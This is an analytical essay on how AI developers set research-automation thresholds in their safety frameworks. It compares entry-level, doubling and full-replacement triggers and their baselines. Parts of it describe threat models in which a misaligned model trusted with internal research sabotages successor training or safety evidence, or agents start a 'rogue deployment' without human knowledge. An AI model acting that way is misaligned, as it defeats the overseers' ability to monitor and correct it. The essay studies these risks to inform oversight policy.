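# Setting AI research automation thresholds below full replacement of human researchers

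## What the thresholds are for and what they are meant to come before

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI systems. Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI treat it as a hazard in its own right, and they have published policies specifying the level of automation at which they will tighten their precautions. These levels range from automating the work of a new hire to automating the work of an entire research staff. The choice of level depends on how much automation it takes before serious harm becomes possible and how long the precautions take to build, both of which are hard to know.

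### Frameworks and thresholds

A framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds in it. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

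A threshold, or trigger, is a stated condition that obliges or prompts a developer to act once it is met. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each type of risk. At the "High" level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level, it requires them while the model is still in development, and it commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some thresholds are less binding. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists what it plans to do at each threshold separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter on its own.

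Most thresholds concern capabilities that could quickly lead to harm. A model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon is dangerous as soon as the wrong person has access to it. Debugging training code does not itself injure anyone, but by METR's count, six of the twelve frameworks name AI research automation as a threat: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

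### Why developers track it

The reason is that automation makes AI development faster and harder to supervise. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants affirmed the concern that people understand and control less of the research as AI systems do more of it. They also affirmed that faster research leaves developers' staff, governments and the public less time to notice a new capability and respond. A safeguard that takes six months to build and test will be ready for a capability that is a year away, but it will be too late if automation cuts that year to three months.

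Anthropic's policy gives much the same reason, that automated AI research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Anthropic also uses AI research as an early proxy for automated research in fields such as weapons development, reasoning that AI systems are probably strongest at work related to their own development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit case for it.

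Automating AI research could improve or weaken oversight of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it actually gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments to check each week while leaving the company with fewer employees who know the code well enough to check it. It can also narrow the gap. AI agents leave extensive logs, and people will tolerate constant monitoring of software that they would not accept for themselves. Staff who no longer write code could also spend the time on review, though they could instead spend it on making models more capable. There is little data on which effect is larger.

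The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. A model finds a better training method, the method yields a better model, and that model finds the next method sooner. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted this kind of "intelligence explosion" in 1964. The process may run slowly or stall, because experiments need computing hardware and a better model does not by itself provide more of it. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that this justifies preparing now. Toner and colleagues add that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp has its own assumptions about how AI research works. A developer that waits for the experts to agree before setting a threshold could therefore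 wait too long.

### From coding assistant to artificial research staff

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into a pipeline of choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from slight, where a person uses AI to suggest hypotheses and does everything else, to complete, where teams of artificial researchers carry out every stage.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress along this range. From 2023, staff copied short snippets out of chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In one experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97%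 of the problem's performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. People still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The essay describes roughly this division of labour throughout, with models executing the work and people deciding what is worth doing and which results to believe.

Developers have set their triggers at quite different points. An entry-level trigger fires when AI can do the job of a junior researcher. A doubling trigger fires when AI progress runs at twice its baseline rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A full-replacement trigger fires when AI can replace the developer's whole research staff.

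The usual unit of progress for the doubling trigger is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer trains with three times as much computation as last year, and its algorithms are also three times as efficient, effective compute has grown ninefold. Two such years multiply to 81-fold growth, so Anthropic describes a doubled rate as something like 81-fold growth in a single year. Growth of 18-fold in a year would fall far short of doubling the rate. Making each researcher twice as productive would not by itself double the rate either, because progress does not increase in proportion to research input.

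### Margin, response time and the two ways to be wrong

A trigger has to fire early enough to be useful, whatever it measures. In a car, for example, the danger point is running out of fuel on the road, and the trigger is the fuel light, which might come on with seven litres left. If the car burns seven litres per hundred kilometres, the margin between the trigger and the danger point is a hundred kilometres, or an hour at a hundred kilometres an hour. The response time runs from when the fuel drops to seven litres until the driver refuels, including any time before the driver notices the light.

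The margin is wide enough if all this takes forty minutes, but if it takes ninety, the car runs out of fuel by the roadside, which is a miss. A broken light that never comes on also produces a miss. A false alarm is the opposite error, where the driver leaves the motorway to refuel even though home is twenty kilometres away and the tank would have lasted. A light that comes on at twenty litres makes misses rarer but false alarms more common, and no setting eliminates both.

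In AI research, the margin can be measured in capability or in time. When progress accelerates, the same capability margin leaves less time. A gap that would take two years to cross at the old pace takes one year at double the pace, while securing a data centre may take as long as ever.

OpenAI deliberately leaves a margin by setting its High level for self-improvement before its Critical level. OpenAI says it must have made significant progress on the security and safety research that Critical will demand by the time a model reaches High. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. This definition puts the threshold close to the danger point itself, so a developer using it has to find its margin elsewhere, for instance in tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the level.

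### Three candidates for the danger point

There is no settled level of AI research automation at which serious harm becomes possible unless precautions are already in place, but there are at least three candidates.

One event that a threshold could be set to come before is full replacement, when AI can do everything the research staff does. AI could then keep improving itself without waiting for people. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic describes a future in which only computing power limits the pace, and rare flaws in a model's goals could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Full replacement has the advantage of being a fairly definite condition, but much of the harm does not seem to require it. METR made this objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company had inferred low risk from the fact that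 its model could not fully automate research. METR wrote that progress could still accelerate massively if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people set the overall direction.

That example suggests another candidate for the threshold, the speed at which progress outruns oversight. It fits the stated reason for having the threshold better than full replacement does, because the feared harm comes from lost time. OpenAI describes the risk at its Critical level as acceleration that leaves current oversight practices unable to identify and contain new dangers. But the speed at which that happens depends on a company's capacity for oversight. A company whose automated review improves along with its automated research might cope with progress at three times the old pace, while one with a thin safety team might lose track at one and a half times.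 Even a company with good internal review could outpace legislatures, labour markets and other human institutions, which Chan and colleagues note may not speed up when AI does.

The remaining candidate may come earliest. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do lasting damage once staff trust it with much of their internal research, even if it is not a brilliant scientist and progress is not fast. Anthropic's policy describes systems that have extensive access, are heavily relied on by the people around them, and have a "moderate" capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Anthropic expects the possibility to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this some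 support. METR studied the most capable internal models at four developers and concluded that agents in use there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. A minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe, though. Research skill is also only a rough guide to this risk, because the risk depends on access and trust, which a developer can withhold from a very capable model or grant to a mediocre one.

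### How the danger point sets the height of the trigger

Whether a trigger is early or late depends on which of these candidates is right. The entries below are rough judgements about order, not measurements.

| Trigger | If the danger is full replacement | If the danger is progress faster than oversight | If the danger is a misaligned model that staff rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches an entry-level researcher | Early, perhaps by years | Probably early | Little margin, or none |
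| AI progress doubles | Probably early, with a margin that shrinks as progress speeds up | Early only if oversight can cope with doubled progress | Probably late |
| AI replaces the whole staff | No margin | Probably late | Late |

Anthropic's thresholds have followed this logic at least in part. In 2025 it had an entry-level trigger, and it explained in its record of changes that the threat behind this trigger was AI systems engaging in sabotage inside the company. A low trigger makes sense for that threat. Anthropic's current policy has no entry-level trigger for research automation. It uses doubling or full replacement instead, and covers misaligned models in a separate entry with its own condition. Whether the higher triggers leave a gap therefore depends on how well that entry works.

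Readers can take even a single trigger as either a warning or the danger itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls Anthropic's trigger an "early warning threshold" and judges that the company's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed it but posed little catastrophic risk. Anthropic describes the same threshold as an attempt to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which sounds much closer to the event itself than to a warning of it. The difference matters in practice now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models, in a November 2026 filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

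Of the three candidates, full replacement is the hardest to defend as the point where danger starts. METR's example of automated execution under human direction shows that extreme acceleration could come earlier, and sabotage by a trusted model requires even less automation. Measuring a threshold's safety margin from full replacement will therefore tend to overstate the margin.

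## Thresholds defined by the human work AI can do

A work-based threshold is met when AI can do a particular human job, or a stated part of one. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published since the start of 2025 contain six such thresholds for AI research. The lowest covers a few hours of programming, and the highest covers a model that outperforms human research scientists. Most definitions are a single sentence, so whether a model meets them depends heavily on how the developer interprets words such as "fully" and "any".

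### Part of a job

The lowest trigger is a checkpoint in the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025. A model reached this checkpoint once it could "autonomously perform a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". The hours refer to how long a human expert would need, and the model might take minutes. Anthropic did not specify how many tasks make a wide range, how often the model had to succeed, or how much the model could cost to run.

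By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model by criminals and other attackers without state backing. It would also publish an update on its progress and start testing for its higher research thresholds. Anthropic did not need to run those tests earlier, because it accepted a model's failure to reach the checkpoint as sufficient proof that the model was below the higher thresholds too.

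OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement dates from April 2025. A model reaches it when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The model assists researchers rather than fully replacing them, so High probably belongs below a threshold for replacing junior staff, even though a mid-career engineer outranks a junior. The order could reverse in practice, since a model might do a weak junior's entire job but help senior staff less than a good engineer would.

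If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers in 2024, a model at the High level would have to add about as much as 1,000 experienced engineers hired to assist them. No company has tried hiring this way, so OpenAI has no direct comparison for a model's impact. OpenAI sets no limit on cost. Security controls are the only precaution it lists specifically for High self-improvement. A model at High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, a similar demand appears only in a more tentative part of the framework, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model can also carry out long, harmful plans without human direction.

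### A whole job, a team, a research staff

A model met Anthropic's entry-level threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic made this a separate threshold in March 2025, when it split its existing thresholds for AI research into two levels. "Remote-only" excludes work that requires physical presence. Anthropic's appendix of detailed definitions repeats the sentence but doesn't explain "fully" or set a cost limit, so a model that could do the job at a hundred times a junior researcher's salary would seem to count.

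The trigger called for the ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. The affirmative case mattered more because Anthropic was concerned about sabotage by the model, which security against theft does little to prevent. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If the policy was ambiguous, the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy would decide what it meant.

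Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose April version covers Google DeepMind's models, bases its threshold on the work of a team rather than one person. A model reaches the threshold if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose aim is to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "Any" could mean every such team, which would put the threshold close to replacing the whole research staff. It could also mean at least one team, in which case automating a small group with routine work might meet the threshold much earlier. Google probably means every team, because it warns that a model at this level could let an attacker reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time, and automating one routine team would hardly do that.

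Google recommends its "Security level 4" for such a model, which may include isolating the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and hardening data centres. It says the whole field would have to do the same, and it can accept weaker security that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk purposes. Development can continue before the safety case is complete.

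Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, includes a full-replacement threshold. It is met if the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The same threshold can also be met through a speed-based test.

The cost limits affect how early each trigger fires. Suppose a research staff costs $1 billion a year. Anthropic's trigger can fire when AI could do the same work for $5 billion, and Google's when the price is nearer $1 billion. If the price of a given amount of AI work halved every six months, Anthropic's looser limit would give about fourteen months' more warning. Even Anthropic's trigger could fire too late if a developer would pay ten times its payroll to get results sooner.

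When a model reaches Anthropic's threshold, the company plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment, ambitious security research, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's public safety roadmap, but Anthropic does not treat those goals as hard commitments. It makes a firmer promise to delay development and deployment if it is clearly ahead of all competitors when it develops such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead.

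The most demanding test is in OpenAI's Critical level, which a model can reach by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls this a leading indicator, meaning a sign that appears before the effect it warns of, and pairs it with a lagging indicator based on speed. It does not specify whether "superhuman" means better than a typical scientist or better than the best, and it gives no cost limit. In one respect the level may be easier to reach than Anthropic's full-replacement trigger, since a superhuman AI scientist that still needed human engineers might qualify. The level's precaution, a halt to further development, is the strictest of the six. OpenAI is deliberately working towards this level. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of the company's three main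 goals.

Some of these definitions are no longer in force or are being revised. Anthropic dropped the checkpoint and the entry-level trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it has amended the new policy four times since. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after a model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. The self-improvement levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rewrite could make it matter less exactly where a trigger is set. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any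 frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. Such a requirement would apply whatever level a model had reached.

### Three hard cases

A model that is strong in some parts of research and weak in others can meet some of these definitions but not others. The definitions also differ in how well they work once AI changes the job they use as a benchmark. The entries below are rough readings of the published wording.

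| Trigger | Model does 95% of a junior's job but cannot learn over months | Model codes better than senior staff but lacks research judgement | AI takes over part of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2-to-8-hour checkpoint | Fires | Fires | Little effect |
| OpenAI's High level | Probably fires | Probably fires | The 2024 baseline keeps the yardstick fixed |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher | Does not fire if "fully" is literal | Unclear | Yardstick moves |
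| Google's "any team" | Probably does not fire | Depends on what "any" means | Yardstick moves |
| Anthropic's whole research staff | Does not fire | Does not fire | Yardstick moves |
| OpenAI's superhuman research scientist | Probably does not fire | Does not fire | Unclear |

A junior researcher improves over the first few months by learning the code, the ideas the team has already tried, and whose results to trust. A model that cannot do this starts every project as a new hire. Suppose it can still do 95% of the job. If the other 5% consists of separate tasks, one person could do those tasks for twenty jobs, and the company would need one junior researcher where it used to need twenty. Yet AI would not have fully automated any of those jobs. Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases would not help, because the missing ability would clearly place the model below the threshold.

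The saving would be smaller if the model's inability to learn undermined the rest of its work. Someone might have to brief it again for each project and catch the same mistakes it made the month before. In that case "95%" would be a misleading description of the model, and there would be good reason for the trigger not to fire. The two situations can have the same percentage of tasks automated, but they differ in how many human hours the job still takes.

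The second model writes better code than senior staff but is bad at judging which problems deserve effort and which results to believe. It easily passes the checkpoint. It probably also reaches OpenAI's High level, which is defined by an engineer who assists a researcher, because the researcher can supply that judgement. Whether it meets the entry-level trigger is less clear, because supervisors usually give juniors their research questions but also expect them to notice when a result looks wrong.

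This model does not meet Anthropic's full-replacement condition, which covers research scientists as well as engineers. Anthropic could in principle hand over all its research engineering to AI and remain below this half of its threshold. That case is close to METR's example of massive acceleration under human direction, so Anthropic would have to rely on the speed-based half to cover it. At Google, whether the model meets the threshold could vary by team, because a team that makes training code run faster needs less of this judgement than one that looks for new kinds of model.

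A threshold defined by a human job is hard to apply when the job changes, even if everyone agrees on what a model can do. A junior researcher who spent 2024 writing code might spend 2026 assigning tasks to agents and checking the results. If "the work of an entry-level researcher" means whatever juniors do at the time of assessment, the threshold can keep moving. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the ones it cannot do, and those become the job. The threshold would be met only when people had no such tasks left to move to. A company might also stop hiring juniors, which would leave no current job to compare the model against.

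OpenAI avoids the retreat by fixing its baseline at 2024. But staff then have to compare the model with a way of working they have given up. Their memory of it gets worse each year, and newer hires never worked that way at OpenAI.

Counting the work that agents do cannot fully replace that comparison. OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). At face value, each researcher has three assistants, while the High level requires one. But the agents may spend some of those days on work that no manager would have paid an engineer to do, such as the tenth variation on an experiment, and three days of that could be worth less than one day of a good engineer's work.

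### Why an entry-level trigger can fire late

People master junior work before senior work, but AI abilities are uneven, so an entry-level trigger may not give early warning. In the Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models, agents far outperformed two human researchers but still needed people to choose the problem.

A career ladder ranks people by the abilities that separate them, such as technical depth or a record of good ideas. It leaves out abilities that nearly all of them share, such as remembering last month's work, which even the most junior employee can do. If AI is weak at one of these shared abilities, the most junior job can include the requirement that is hardest for AI to meet.

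"Fully" then makes the trigger depend on AI's weakest relevant ability. Acceleration depends on all the abilities together, and it can become large while one of them is still missing. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If AI does 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 28% of the original time, so the researcher gets through it about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does 95% of the work twenty times as fast, the researcher gets through the job about ten times as fast. Neither case would meet the entry-level trigger, because a person still has to do some of the job. These figures are for research labour only. AI progress would speed up by less, but it could still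 speed up a good deal before AI had fully automated even one junior position.

The entry-level trigger might also give little warning, firing only weeks before the full-replacement trigger. By the time a model's weakest skill matches a junior researcher's, the model could be far better at everything else, and the company could run thousands of copies. The earlier judgement that an entry-level trigger could come years before full replacement assumes that this does not happen.

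Whether a threshold set at replacing entry-level researchers gives early warning of full replacement depends on which ability AI acquires last. Junior and senior researchers both need to learn over months, so if AI acquires that ability last, it may become able to do both jobs at about the same time. Juniors need much less research judgement, so if judgement comes last, AI could reach the entry-level threshold long before it can replace senior staff. There is no strong reason yet to be confident of either order.

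The 2-to-8-hour checkpoint has the opposite bias. Short software tasks with a clear goal are among the things AI does best, so models reach the checkpoint before they can do a whole job. That makes it a better warning of acceleration than the entry-level trigger, but also more likely to cause false alarms.

### Jobs are easier to picture than growth rates

The main argument for work-based triggers is that they are easier to assess. A research manager who has trained several new hires can form an opinion on whether a model could replace the next one, while telling whether the pace of AI progress has doubled requires choosing a measure of progress, estimating how it would have changed without AI, and working out how much of the difference is due to automation. Anthropic concedes that its current threshold, which is mostly worded in terms of speed, "has proven difficult to operationalize". It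 also suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible.

Judgements about jobs are also quicker to collect, since a developer can survey its researchers in a week, whereas a change in the rate of progress may take months to show up in the data. Developers are well placed to collect this evidence. Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it reasons that its own experience is a fair guide to what its models can do. The same reasoning would not work for biological weapons, because an attacker might try much harder than the developer's testers.

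Still, two managers may agree that a model could replace a new hire while picturing quite different hires. A third may say it couldn't because it lacks one ability, even if it has taken over most of the team's work. A yes-or-no survey will not show how much of the work the model has taken over.

Most of these problems come from the word "fully" and from not tying the job to a date, and a developer could fix both while still using the job as the measure. It could ask how many human hours are still necessary to produce what a junior researcher produced in 2024, and set the trigger at, say, a fifth of the original number. This measure would detect a model that does 95% of the work, provided the other 5% really is separate, and the hours would not fall just because juniors had moved on to other tasks. OpenAI's High level already has a fixed date and does not require full replacement, but it has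 no numerical threshold.

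## Thresholds defined by the speed of AI progress

A speed-based threshold is crossed when AI progress outpaces a baseline by a stated amount, regardless of which jobs AI is doing. It can cover the case METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking, in which research accelerates substantially before AI has fully automated it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a speed-based threshold, and each uses a different baseline. OpenAI's requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's a doubling, while Google gives no number.

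### Anthropic's doubled rate

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic set its upper threshold for AI research at "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning growth in effective compute. The threshold would fire if the world's most capable model gained as much in one year as models had gained in two years at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic built that average from three estimates. The computation that developers used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run were worth another 3-fold. These gains multiply:

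4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold in one year

35 × 35 = 1,225-fold in two years, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000-fold

To convert growth of this kind into a speed multiple (the current rate of progress divided by the baseline rate), divide the logarithms:

speed multiple = log(actual yearly growth) / log(baseline yearly growth)

By this formula, 1,000-fold growth is 1.94 times the baseline speed, so the rounding has little effect. The estimates behind the baseline matter more. Anthropic called the 3-fold figure informal. 1,000-fold growth would be about 2.2 times the baseline speed if the true figure was 2-fold, and about 1.7 times if it was 5-fold.

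The 2025 threshold referred to a model's ability to cause the acceleration, but the numerical test didn't require AI to be the cause. Taken literally, the test could have been met by a boom in chip-building with no help from AI. Once the threshold was met, Anthropic would need security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model. It also expected to need an affirmative case about misaligned goals, as at its entry-level threshold.

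Anthropic's current wording, from July 2026, includes a condition on the cause. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's aggregate capabilities, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A one-off gain might therefore not count, for example if agents took over all routine coding and no similar work was left to automate.

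Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress is now 81-fold growth in a year, down from 1,000-fold. The threshold is still a doubling, but the baseline fell from 35-fold to 9-fold annual growth. Against the older baseline, 81-fold growth would be only about 1.2 times the normal speed.

The word "expects" can let the threshold be met much earlier, because Anthropic can act on a forecast without waiting for a year of data. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic should look or how confident it must be. Two careful forecasters with the same evidence could conclude that the threshold was met a year apart, if one acts on an even chance of doubling within two years and the other waits until doubling is likely within six months.

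### OpenAI's fivefold test and Google's unnumbered one

OpenAI's Critical level has a speed-based test as well as one based on a superhuman research scientist. A model meets the speed-based test if it causes a "generational" improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, sped up to four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

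If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a fivefold speed-up would make it grow about 59,000-fold. Better methods would have to provide nearly all of that improvement, because a company whose computing power triples every year gains about 50% in twenty weeks but only 9% in four. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to meet this test just by buying more chips.

The requirement to sustain the pace for several months guards against a false alarm from one lucky release. But OpenAI doesn't say how many months, or how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. Model names aren't a reliable guide, because a company can give a small update a new name.

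One possible measure of AI progress is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). It would give everyone the same scale, but the proposal concerns base models, before the later training that teaches them to reason and use tools, so it could leave out a speed-up in that later training. The measure is poorly suited to the step from o1 to o3, for example, because both are reasoning models.

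Google's speed-based threshold is met when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't say how much is substantial or which years are historical, so one manager could reasonably apply the phrase to a 30% speed-up while another required a doubling. Because the wording is in the past tense, a forecast of acceleration would not meet the threshold.

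Google has separate "alert thresholds" for early warning, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up enough to make the safety buffer inadequate, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. These alerts partly make up for the backward-looking definition, but the public framework gives no numbers for them either.

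Google recommends "Security level 3" for a model at this level, one step below its recommendation for full automation of research teams. It reasons that acceleration will come from models built into a company's workflows, so someone who stole only the model's weights would gain less. The safety-case requirement is the same at both levels.

### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

In a simple model, doubling researchers' productivity less than doubles the pace of progress. In the 9-fold baseline, computation and algorithms each contribute a 3-fold gain a year. Each supplies half of the progress, because log 3 is half of log 9. If AI doubles the amount of research labour, algorithms improve faster, but computation still grows 3-fold a year because faster researchers do not speed up chip factories.

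They probably don't improve twice as fast. Some of the extra researchers will repeat each other's work or wait for the same hardware, and others will work on less promising ideas. One way to represent this is to let the speed of algorithmic progress grow with the square root of research labour. Doubling labour then makes algorithmic progress √2, or about 1.41, times as fast:

yearly gain from algorithms = 3^1.41 ≈ 4.7-fold

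yearly growth in effective compute = 3 × 4.7 ≈ 14-fold, up from 9-fold

speed multiple = (1 + 1.41) / 2 ≈ 1.2

Doubling research labour speeds up overall progress by about a fifth. To double the speed of overall progress, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Growth in computation would still supply a factor of 3, so better algorithms would have to supply a factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Under the square-root rule, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

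The answer is sensitive to the assumed square root. If algorithmic progress were proportional to labour, doubling labour would give a speed multiple of 1.5, and doubling the rate of progress would take three times the labour. With a fourth root, doubling labour would give a multiple of only about 1.1, and doubling the rate would take 81 times the labour. The split between computation and algorithms matters less. Anthropic estimates that algorithms and post-training improvements supplied about 60% of progress from 2018 to 2024. With that share, doubling the rate would take about seven times the labour instead of nine.

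This model also connects the speed-based triggers to the work-based ones. In the Amdahl's law examples above, AI that sped up 80% of the work made a researcher 3.6 times as fast, and speeding up 95% made them about ten times as fast. If those gains are equivalent to 3.6 and ten times the labour, AI progress would be about 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast. In the second case, Anthropic's doubling trigger could fire before its old entry-level trigger, because people would still do 5% of every research job.

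The labour figures may be too generous. Extra researchers need computation for their experiments, but in the model they get no more of it than before. Work that AI does not speed up can also limit overall progress. The discussion of a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa gives an example from programming. If tasks other than coding originally took half of the working time, and each piece of code still requires the same amount of that other work, even instant coding can at most double code output.

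Staff surveys are therefore a poor way to tell whether the doubling trigger has been met. Researchers who say they get twice as much done may be describing a speed multiple of about 1.2. METR found that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

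A developer could still use productivity as an early sign. Suppose effective research labour doubles every four months as AI improves. Labour would then take about nine months to grow from twice the original level to nine times, so a reliable finding of doubled productivity would give about nine months' warning of doubled progress. That may be enough time to set up better monitoring, but probably not to build a data centre that can withstand attack by a state.

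### Progress that would otherwise have slowed

A speed-based trigger also needs a baseline, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without help from AI. In April 2026, Anthropic defined doubling entirely against that rate, as twice "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions". This definition becomes a problem when other sources of progress start to decline.

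Suppose effective compute has been growing 9-fold a year. Then chips become scarce and the easier ideas run out, so that growth without AI would fall to 3-fold a year, which is half the old speed on a log scale. AI makes up the difference, and growth stays at 9-fold. Progress is now twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it was last year. Under the April wording, this counted as a doubled rate, so the trigger could have fired.

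Anthropic ruled out that reading in July. Progress must now also be twice the fastest rate that the company has observed without significant contributions from AI over an extended period, meaning at least three model generations. In the example, growth would have to reach 81-fold. Since July, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead" there.

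Anthropic kept the old baseline alongside the new one, so the higher one sets the threshold. Suppose a spending boom would have raised growth from 9-fold to 27-fold without AI's help. Growth of 81-fold would be twice the historical speed but only a third faster than the boom alone. Meeting the threshold would take 729-fold growth (27 × 27), which is twice the speed of the boom alone. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the rule as twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That summary is accurate unless progress without AI would have been faster than that earlier rate.

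There is a reasonable case for the July revision. Anthropic argues that the rate of progress may stay flat if slowdowns from other causes keep offsetting AI's contribution. The revision also fits the worry about lost time, because a safeguard that takes six months to build is no more likely to be late if new capabilities arrive no faster than before.

The case against it is that the rate of progress can stay flat while who does the research changes greatly. In the example, AI might produce half of all progress, and people could lose track of how the work is done. A misaligned model would also have more opportunity for sabotage, though Anthropic covers that danger in a separate entry.

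The offset could also end suddenly. If new chip factories open and growth without AI returns to 9-fold, AI that still doubles the rate will push growth to 81-fold, even if the models haven't improved. Unless Anthropic had forecast the recovery, its trigger would fire only after the acceleration had begun, although AI's contribution had been just as large a year earlier.

The revision seems right for a trigger meant to mark acceleration when it happens, but not for one meant to warn of it beforehand. A company could get that warning by tracking AI's contribution separately, even while the overall rate of progress is flat. This would take some guesswork, but Anthropic already has to estimate how fast progress would be without AI to apply its current rule.

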